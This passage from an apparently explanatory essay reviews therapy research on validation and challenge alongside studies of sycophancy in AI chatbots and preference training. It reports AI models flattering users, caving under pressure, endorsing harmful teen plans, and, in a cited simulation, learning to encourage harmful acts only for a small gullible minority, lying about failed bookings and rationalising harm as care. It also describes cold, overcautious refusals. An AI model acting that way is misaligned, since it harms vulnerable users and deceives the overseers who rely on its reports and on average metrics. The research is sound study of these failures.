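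Raters scored both models above the Reddit comments, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. They also rated GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, on which GPT-5 did slightly better, although GPT-5 was newer and had stronger results on standard benchmarks. Both models have since been superseded, but the result is still instructive because raters preferred GPT-4o even though they noticed it was more concerned to please.

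That judgment may have been sound. GPT-4o's advice could have been enough better to outweigh a little flattery. But its warmth could also have made the advice seem more effective than it was, much as clients who like a therapist seem to rate everything about the therapist highly. The study cannot separate these explanations, because the raters were only predicting long-term benefit and no one found out whether the people who wrote the posts became more disciplined.

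The "experts" were teachers, human-resources staff, fitness coaches and counselors, and Kumar and colleagues concede that the word may not strictly apply to them. Clinicians might judge better, especially about risks that a layperson would miss, but like the raters in preference training, they would not see what happened next. Asking raters about long-term benefit directs their attention to it but gives them no feedback to help them learn to judge it.

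### Thumbs up from users at risk

User ratings from real conversations avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. It looked for disempowerment, defined as a person coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript whether this had happened, so they mostly measured the potential for it. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each relevant conversation from none to severe, and its grades were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases.

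In one group of conversations that illustrates what the grades captured, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were dating. Claude wrote the messages for them, including emojis, and gave instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. In other conversations, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about personal matters, at about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and 5% for health, compared with under 1% for software development.

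Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation, and this held for all three kinds of potential.

A few conversations contained signs of actual harm. When users had acted on a message or judgment that was not their own, the share of thumbs up was well below average. Many of these users had already expressed regret in the conversation, for example by writing "it wasn't me" about a text Claude had drafted. But when users had come to believe something false, ratings were above average, and most of these users went on believing it. Ratings seem to reflect harm only when the user notices it.

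This evidence is suggestive at best. The users who rate conversations with a thumbs up or down are a small and unusual group. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some of the flagged conversations may have done no harm, since a shy person can have good reasons to want help with a text message. The researchers also identified certain harms by looking for regret, so low ratings for those conversations are unsurprising.

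The researchers also tested whether a later stage of training favors disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model (also called a reward model), trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the highest-scoring one. If the model's scores had the same bias as users' ratings, selecting from more replies should have produced disempowering ones more often. The rate barely rose or fell. Adding honesty and harmlessness to the criteria may have removed the bias found in raw user ratings, but it did not make the preference model select against disempowering replies.

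### Why developers still need satisfaction

Developers should still pay attention to what users like, because a treatment cannot help people who have left it. Swift and Greenberg, in *Premature Discontinuation in Adult Psychotherapy*, describe dropout as a widespread problem that stops otherwise effective therapies from working. Pedersen, Havnen and colleagues summarize earlier research linking satisfaction to staying in treatment and dissatisfaction to leaving it. Some patients are no doubt dissatisfied and leave because the therapy isn't working, but in those cases their dissatisfaction correctly reflects the therapy's failure to help.

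Clients' preferences are also evidence of what will suit them. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy*, a meta-analysis, found that clients benefit from getting the kind of therapy they prefer, whatever their age or the length of treatment. Preferring a kind of therapy is different from enjoying the sessions, though. A client who asks for a blunt therapist has thought about what she needs, and may not enjoy the sessions. Letting users choose whether an assistant acts as a coach or a collaborator, as Anderson and colleagues propose, would likewise draw on what users know about their own needs.

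Low ratings are probably more informative than high ones. In the Norwegian sample of 338 patients, the most common score was the maximum, so high scores could not distinguish good care from excellent care. But 36% chose one of the two lower answers when asked whether the service had met their needs, and a third wrote comments. An assistant's users may also be unhappy because it misread their question, gave a wrong phone number or lectured them, and a developer who attributed all such complaints to a dislike of hard truths would miss these failures.

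However, some useful help feels bad at first. *Helping Opioid Use Disorder and PTSD with Exposure (HOPE)*, a small pilot of a treatment for people with both opioid addiction and trauma, found that satisfaction tended to rise, from about 28 out of 32 at the first session to 31 by the twelfth. It dipped at the fourth session, when patients began imaginal exposure, which means going back over the traumatic memory in detail. A dip would be expected at that point, but the differences between sessions were not statistically significant, so it may have been chance. The advice groups in Luettgau and colleagues' trial also felt slightly worse than the hobbies group right after the conversation, but there was no sign of this difference at the follow-up.

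A developer who trained only on ratings from the fourth session might have removed the exposure. Patients in the pilot had agreed to a trauma-focused treatment and had eight more sessions to change their minds about it. Someone who asks an assistant about a breakup has not agreed to such treatment and can close the chat if the first hard question comes too early.

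## Validation and challenge

Therapists also risk losing a client when they ask the first hard question, and they reduce that risk by showing beforehand that they understand the client. Validation means telling a person that their feelings are understandable, which does not require agreeing with their beliefs or plans. Challenge means questioning a belief, interpretation or plan to help the person.

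### Six levels of validation

The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), a treatment for people at high risk of suicide. She teaches validation as six steps, which Linehan describes in *Levels of Validation*:

1. Pay attention.
2. Reflect back what the person said or did, without judging it.
3. Work out what the person probably feels but has not said, and say it.
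4. Show that you understand what caused the reaction.
5. Acknowledge whatever is actually valid in it.
6. Treat the person as an equal who makes mistakes like everybody else.

The difference between levels four and five matters most for an assistant. Linehan calls level four easy, because everything has a cause. A therapist can use it even when a fear is unfounded, for example by telling a client that a tight chest is bound to frighten her after her father's heart attack. At level five, the therapist also makes a claim about the world, and that claim may be wrong.

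Suppose the man with the resignation letter adds that his manager is trying to force him out. An assistant can reply that it sees why he thinks so, given that he has lost two projects without explanation. But it doesn't have the evidence to agree that the manager wants him gone, because it has heard only one side. In its guidance, NHS Scotland similarly advises helping patients to separate an experience from the reasons they give for it and the conclusions they draw.

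Validation is central to DBT, but *The who and what of validation* points out that researchers have done little to test how or why it works. One plausible explanation is that it makes emotions less intense, so people can learn to manage them.

### How therapists combine the two

*First do no harm* traces DBT to the 1970s, when Linehan tried to treat chronically suicidal people with methods aimed at changing their behavior. Clients found this invalidating, and many withdrew from therapy. But she did not think compassion alone was enough, because she believed that staff's efforts to help her during her own psychiatric admission had reinforced her suicidal behavior. DBT therefore pairs acceptance with change. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* describes a skill called "check the facts" as the counterpart to validation. A client who concludes from his anger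 that the other person must have done something wrong learns to accept the anger and look separately at what the other person did.

In cognitive therapy, therapist and client treat a belief as a hypothesis and test it together. If a client fears heart disease, theory A might be that she has a dangerous heart condition, and theory B that her heart is healthy but she worries about it severely. The therapist doesn't insist on theory B. Together they write down what each theory predicts and compare the predictions with what happens, for instance when she climbs the stairs without checking her pulse.

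Clients sometimes become angry or go quiet when a therapist challenges them. The therapist can then ask what happened, admit any part in it and try a different approach. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 11 studies, Catherine Eubanks and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.29 between repairing such strains and a better outcome, though strains may also be easier to repair with clients who are already improving. An assistant can't attempt a repair if the user has already closed the chat.

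### Doubt, reassurance, relief and doubt again

People with health anxiety persistently fear serious illness. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted, distressing thoughts and feel driven to repeat actions that relieve the distress, such as washing or checking. Both conditions often lead people to ask for reassurance repeatedly. For example, a woman feels her chest tighten and worries about her heart. She asks her partner, who says it is nothing, and she relaxes. An hour later she wonders whether he was really listening, and asks again.

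In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed 20 patients in the UK, ten with OCD and ten with health anxiety. Eight in each group sought reassurance daily. All ten with OCD said it usually made them feel better, compared with half of those with health anxiety. Both groups said the doubts soon came back. One patient described leaving a doctor's consulting room and immediately thinking of something else she should have asked.

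*The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* gives the usual explanation for why fear persists despite reassurance. Reassurance makes the threat seem smaller and passes some of the responsibility to whoever gives it, but the person never learns that the feared event would not have happened anyway. The paper cites research in which people who sought reassurance had more severe obsessions, though this could also mean that severe obsessions drive people to seek reassurance.

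Refusing to answer also has drawbacks. Without reassurance, the interviewed patients typically became more afraid, and some with OCD felt angry or abandoned. Most kept asking or looked for someone else to ask. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare withholding reassurance to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. They suggest helping patients seek support instead, meaning encouragement or help coping with distress, without judging how real the danger is. Patients may need to be taught to do this, since seven of the ten with health anxiety could not think of a time they had sought support for it.

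Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that a chatbot can be a stronger source of reassurance than a partner because it answers at once, sounds certain, addresses the exact fear and doesn't get tired of answering. They worry that this removes the discomfort and delay that patients need in exposure treatment, where they face a fear without performing the usual ritual. They acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what patients learn from exposure.

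### Three replies to one message

Suppose the woman is 30 and her father had a heart attack. At 10 p.m. she writes to an assistant: "My chest is tight again, same as last week. The doctor said my heart was fine, but what if he missed something? Please just tell me it isn't my heart." She has asked three times since 7 p.m., and each answer calmed her for less than an hour.

A sycophantic reply would be: "It's definitely not your heart. You're young, your tests were fine and you clearly know your body well. You can relax now, and you can ask me again whenever you need to." This reply expresses more certainty than anyone has and invites her to repeat the cycle. A sycophantic assistant could also side with her fear, praise her for trusting her instincts and list rare conditions that doctors overlook.

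A cold reply would be: "You have already asked this. Repeated reassurance-seeking makes anxiety worse. I can't give medical advice, so please contact a professional." The claim about reassurance-seeking is probably true, but the reply doesn't help her get through the next hour, and she may well ask another chatbot.

A clinically sound reply could be: "That sounds frightening, and after your father's heart attack I can see why a tight chest makes you think of your own heart. If this feels different from last week, or you have pain spreading to your arm or jaw, trouble breathing or faintness, call an ambulance now. If it's the same feeling, I don't think a fourth answer will help, because the reassurance from the first three wore off so quickly. The doctor may have missed something, or your heart may be fine and you may keep wanting one more answer because you're worried. Which explanation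 fits this evening better? You could try leaving the question unanswered for half an hour. Is there someone at home you could sit with, or would you like help planning that time?"

This reply validates her fear and its cause without telling her that her heart is healthy. It uses her own evening to explain why it doesn't answer her question, and it offers support instead of reassurance. The ambulance warning is a compromise, because listing symptoms may lead her to check for them, but an assistant cannot examine her. The first time she asked, a plain account of what the doctor's tests can and cannot rule out would have been ordinary, useful information.

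An assistant has no treatment contract with the user, so it has to explain what it is doing when it challenges them. The user might still rate a sycophantic reply highest at the time, and preference training would then favor that reply.

### When challenge does harm

In *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a waitlist or to a two-session check-up of their drinking, in either a confrontational or a client-centered style. In the confrontational style, the therapist pressed the evidence of a problem and disputed the client's objections. In the client-centered style, the therapist gave feedback but responded with empathy and did not argue. This second style is close to motivational interviewing, in which a counselor draws out the person's own reasons for changing.

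Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and was still down a year later. A confrontational therapist style produced more resistance, which predicted worse results at one year. The more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65).

That correlation is large, but it does not show that confrontation caused the drinking. The sample was small, the two styles did not differ significantly in their overall effect, and clients determined to keep drinking may have provoked more argument. Clients in both groups heard unwelcome facts about their drinking, so the trial offers some reason to avoid arguing about such facts, but not to withhold them.

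Sometimes the belief being challenged is true. Psychiatric Times' *Validation of Minoritized Experiences* distinguishes distress caused by unfair conditions from distress caused by mistaken thinking, as when someone with panic disorder believes that a fast heartbeat signals a heart attack. Asking an employee who faces discrimination to test whether he is imagining it would add to the harm.

### Whether chatbots push back

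In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and four versions of Meta's Llama against clinical guidelines. They gave the models instructions based on those guidelines so that the models had the best chance of doing well.

In one experiment, Moore and colleagues tested models for stigma by having them read 72 descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles. The models answered 14 questions about each description, such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model did so 75% of the time. No model showed stigma toward people with ordinary troubles. The researchers acknowledge that survey answers may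 not predict how a model treats someone in conversation. Still, making a model less agreeable would not by itself make it a better counselor, because it could be harsh for bad reasons, such as stigma.

The other experiment tested replies to ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania, and obsessions or compulsions. In one message, a user mentions losing a job and then asks about tall bridges, and an appropriate reply would not name any. The researchers also inserted the messages into transcripts of real therapy. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time overall, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. The models did best on mania and worst on delusions. On obsessions and compulsions, most models replied appropriately about 60% of the time, though the largest Llama almost always did.

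Five commercial chatbots, including Pi, 7 Cups' Noni and a "Therapist" on Character.AI, replied appropriately about half the time. Noni and the Character.AI therapist both named bridges. The figure is rough because each chatbot was tested on only ten messages. Replies were also scored on a single yes-or-no question, which could not measure tact.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025), a psychiatrist, tested longer conversations. He posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations of 15 to 30 minutes with ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, companion apps and therapy apps. Each teenager asked the chatbot to support two bad plans, and Clark pressed it to take a position. He counted only explicit support as an endorsement.

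The chatbots endorsed the proposed plan in 19 of 60 cases (32%) according to the paper's text, but both of its tables add up to 20. All ten chatbots opposed a manic boy's plan to try cocaine, and nine opposed another boy's plan to bring a knife to school. But nine endorsed a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to AI friends, praising it with words such as "mature" and "bold". Three supported a 14-year-old's wish to date his 24-year-old teacher. Several raised concerns at first but gave way under pressure. ChatGPT and Gemini each endorsed one plan, while the companion app Nomi endorsed five.

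The chatbots seem to have recognized familiar dangers such as drugs and weapons much better than they recognized a harmful plan that sounded like self-care. However, one person chose the chatbots, played the teenagers and scored the replies, and no human therapists took the same test. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the rates describe chatbots from 2025 or earlier.

### What a rule would have to specify

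Chatbots already treat users inconsistently. Among the online posts in *Reassurance Robots* (2026), one person with OCD reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions, while another reported that a chatbot had encouraged compulsions. *Prioritizing Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy* (Anvari and Wehbe, 2026) proposes replacing "constant agreement" with "constructive confrontation", but that phrase does not specify when an assistant should confront someone, or about what.

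A usable rule would have the assistant validate feelings and their causes freely, but endorse beliefs and plans only as far as the evidence supports them. With the depressed girl, it could recognize that being around people is exhausting and still question whether she should avoid them for a month. The assistant should also address immediate danger directly in its first reply, and change its approach when a user keeps asking a question it has already answered well. For most adult decisions, raising one clear concern is probably enough. The assistant can then help. It should revise its assessment if it learns new facts, but it shouldn't pretend to have done so because the user insisted.

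The hardest part is getting evidence about the user, because an assistant usually knows only what they have typed. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites a study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt more relieved. The same medical answer can therefore suit one user and harm another, and the assistant may not be able to tell from a single message which user it is talking to. When it is unsure, it is safer for the assistant to ask a question than to offer a diagnosis.

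Developers would also have to test whether a chatbot challenges users unnecessarily. A chatbot that opposed every plan would have scored perfectly in Clark's simulation, so a fair test needs to include sensible plans and true beliefs as well as harmful ones.

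## Sycophancy: how training on approval produces it and what it does to users

In Clark's simulation, several chatbots raised a concern about a teenager's plan and then gave in when he pressed them. Few developers intend this behavior. The usual explanation is that preference training turns raters' slight preference for agreeable replies into a habit of agreeing.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) supplied early evidence for this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, which newer models have since replaced. The assistants gave an argument or a poem more praise when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

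They then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that raters had compared. GPT-4 labeled how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from these labels. Each feature changed the chance that a rater would choose a reply by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but raters also favored truthful replies.

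### How a small preference becomes a habit

Optimization can enlarge even a difference of a few points. Suppose raters compare two replies to the woman who wants to break off contact with her sister. Reply A tells her she deserves better, and reply B asks whether this has happened before. If raters choose A in 55% of comparisons, the formula that links rewards to choices implies that the reward model learns to score A higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

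Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what optimization does with such a gap. In the ideal case, training reweights each reply according to its reward:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly training favors high rewards. β increases as the developer weakens the penalty for departing from the starting model. If A and B are the only possible replies, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.2β).

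| β | Share of reply A if it starts at 50% | Share of reply A if it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% |
| 5 | 73% | 41% |
| 10 | 88% | 65% |
| 20 | 98% | 93% |

At β = 1, an assistant that started out giving replies A and B equally often gives A 55% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it. At β = 20, it gives A almost every time, even though raters chose B in 45% of comparisons. The example is artificial, since a real model can produce far more than two replies, which can differ in many ways at once.

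The same arithmetic can reduce sycophancy. If raters had picked B 55% of the time, A would have fallen from 50% to about 2% at β = 20. To find out whether real reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user suggests or defends a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

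Optimization therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues' 2023 experiments also gave mixed results. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its reward model, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training on human-written text probably contributed. The reward model also scored a persuasive sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction for 95% of 266 common misconceptions. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

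Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 on reply A would cancel the raters' preference, so training would leave the assistant's behavior unchanged. They have not trained a model this way. The method also depends on knowing when the user is wrong, which is feasible for trivia but much harder for a quarrel between sisters.

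### When raters prefer agreement

Raters may prefer agreement for the good reason that the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separates this case from others. The researchers graded replies from three preference datasets on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. For each dataset, they then calculated how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply in a pair than the less agreeable one.

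The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic dataset that the 2023 study used, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own questions. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from people in five countries. In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreeing was appropriate. This makes it less likely that raters simply enjoy flattery.

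The result looks worse for conversations where people seek personal advice. When users made unfounded claims about morals or relationships, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but it was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own messages, because they hold the mistaken belief themselves. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this idea, but the comparison is not a proper test because the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to raters.

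Developers who use a language model as the rater can run into the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded replies that "validate" users' views and marked down replies that challenged them. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on criteria that emphasized one of 20 values or its opposite. Copies trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to emphasize the opposite. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points.

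These effects are modest, and the researchers deliberately chose values likely to produce them. Randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions. Still, a developer who wants a supportive assistant has to specify what "supportive" means. Criteria that separate a person's feelings from their beliefs, as therapists do, would prevent at least this mistake.

### Training for warmth

Warmth can have a similar effect even when nobody asks for agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models on existing replies that had been rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions called for empathy, reassurance, validation of feelings and an inclusive "we", as if talking to a close friend. They also required every factual detail to stay the same.

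The warm models nevertheless made more errors than the originals. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false beliefs, especially when the message expressed sadness. One possible reason is that models first train on human writing, in which people who comfort each other seldom correct each other at the same time. The finding matters for emotional support because developers would most want an assistant to be warm with sad users. It does not show that warmth must reduce accuracy, and training examples that combine comfort with correction might avoid the problem.

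### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's second postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

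The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using people's feedback and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI already trained its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably added to the sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, explained more briefly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

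Before the release, automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally had good results. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

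The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that has become better at winning approval will tend to do well on such a test, whatever else has changed.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. To reduce the damage, it changed the system prompt that night (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

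The episode fits the approval mechanism, but outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no measurements.

### What models learn from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of user ratings by making them the reward. Training started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the model replied to many invented users, other language models simulated the users' ratings, and training made well-rated replies more likely.

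In a therapy-like setting, simulated users described a temptation, such as drug use, theft or violence, and said they wanted to give in. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them, and even gave advice on how to act on the temptation.

Real users vary, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mixed population. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whose invented background described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

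The incentive favors this because a model that can tell the groups apart can earn high ratings from both, while a model that treats everyone alike must disappoint one group. The model doesn't need an explicit label to distinguish them, since the result also held when the background did not call the users gullible.

Such a narrow change is hard to detect. If harmful encouragement went from never to always among 2% of users, the average across all users would rise by only two percentage points. The models trained with this minority scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies.

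Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. But in a ticket-booking setting where bookings sometimes failed, the model stopped lying about the failures and began talking users out of their trips instead. When the researchers asked a therapy-trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. Developers therefore cannot treat an assistant's stated concern for wellbeing as evidence that its advice is sound.

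The simulation does not show how common this would be with real people, because the researchers decided which users would reward bad advice, such as encouragement to use drugs, and instructed a language model to rate accordingly. Each therapy conversation was one message and one reply, and no simulated user came back later with regrets. Companies also combine user ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI did. The researchers reproduced the harmful behavior in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, but these are still small compared with leading assistants. The study is best read as showing what training on ratings alone can produce, including in a group of users too small to affect the averages developers usually watch.

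### Effects on people in conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied how sycophancy affects users. Their experiments compared sycophantic replies with less agreeable ones about conflicts between people.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) summarize two of the findings in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. AI models endorsed users' behavior far more often than other people did, even when the behavior involved deception or manipulation, and this validation made people less willing to repair their relationships. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again. Return visits, which OpenAI counts as a sign of usefulness, could therefore rise along with the harm to users' relationships.

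These results concern what people intended, not what they later did, and someone who is angry after a chat may still apologize the next morning. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to wanting to come back to a product, which can be healthy, rather than to continued use that a person finds hard to give up. Some participants in a conflict are also in the right, so being less willing to make amends is not always a mistake. The result is worrying mainly because the model receives only one side's account, which isn't enough to identify those cases.

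Sycophancy may also lose its appeal once people notice it. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which excessive agreement from a very friendly chatbot reduced trust because people found it insincere. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), one user describes asking ChatGPT about a dispute with a coworker. It endorsed every suspicion and praised the user's bravery. The user later decided they had read too much into the situation and that following the advice would have created a conflict where there was none.

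### Users who value the affirmation

That account comes from a collection of 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments on Reddit's ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025, which both papers use. Noshin and colleagues counted words associated with emotions and estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behavior and 9.5% was negative. The closeness of these figures means little because the researchers found the posts with a list of keywords, word counts miss context, and people who discuss ChatGPT on Reddit are not typical of its users. The posts and comments are more useful for the range of experiences they describe.

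Among the critics, a person with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request and then offered more, which kept the worry going. Someone building a startup tested it with deliberately bad ideas and got approval for all of them. Another user lost all motivation for a project after concluding that their confidence in it had rested on flattery. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions to make the model less agreeable. Some users found it helped to ask questions that gave no hint of the answer they hoped for.

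Other users valued the affirmation, particularly people who were isolated, had low self-esteem or were dealing with trauma. They said it had helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis, and some said it had saved their lives. A self-described mental-health practitioner admired replies about how much courage it took to seek support. Others compared ChatGPT's manner to unconditional positive regard, the psychologist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgment.

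Noshin and colleagues conclude that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be misguided. Their evidence supports keeping affirmation, but much of what the forum users praise is validation, which a developer could keep while removing unjustified agreement. Removing both would have drawbacks, since users in the forum also complained when ChatGPT became cold.

One discussion that is harder to settle this way concerned a woman going through a divorce. She had found ChatGPT helpful, although a critic said it only flattered her and never challenged her. Another user replied that this was apparently what she needed. Perhaps it was, and an outsider should be slow to tell her otherwise. But she could not compare her experience with talking to an assistant that was equally kind and occasionally disagreed.

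### How often models agree when they shouldn't

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured sycophancy in 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people. Each message contained a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify, along with some pressure to agree, such as flattery or an emotional appeal. An AI grader judged whether each reply failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. In a check on 299 replies, the grader agreed with the majority of three human raters 92% of the time.

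The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst, so a single figure for AI assistants would be misleading. The models agreed most often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, in 34.2% of cases on average, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. An assistant that behaves this way is least likely to correct people who may have nobody else to correct them.

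The problem got worse when the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. The average rate rose by 7 points. It rose for every model, though by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. This is a problem for the coach that Anderson and colleagues propose, which has to remember a user's goals to hold the user to them.

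The researchers wrote these messages to provoke agreement, so the rates are useful for comparing models but don't show how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use. The test also scores only one reply to each message, so it would miss an assistant that disagrees at first and gives in after an hour of argument.

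## Reinforcement of delusions, mania and grandiose beliefs

An assistant that gives in after an hour of argument is most worrying when the user's belief is a symptom of illness. Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who became convinced during long chatbot conversations that they had discovered new physics, awakened a conscious machine or contacted the dead. Researchers call such a conversation a delusional spiral when the user and chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs.

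The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. Common kinds of delusion are persecutory ("they are watching me") and grandiose ("I have been chosen"). Grandiosity, an inflated sense of one's importance, talents or powers, also has milder forms that are not illnesses, such as overrating one's own startup. Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, usually lasting a week or more, in which people sleep little, talk fast and take risks they would normally avoid. Psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganized thinking.

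"AI psychosis" is a journalists' term. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a description of timing, not an established diagnosis. Nobody has shown that psychosis that begins around the time of chatbot use has distinct symptoms, a distinct course or a distinct treatment. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre also prefers "AI-associated", which doesn't imply that the chatbot caused the psychosis. Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions" because the reports they studied concern that one symptom.

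### One patient, two episodes

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She had been treated for depression, anxiety and ADHD, and took a prescription stimulant, but had never had psychosis or mania. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o. She asked it, among other things, whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

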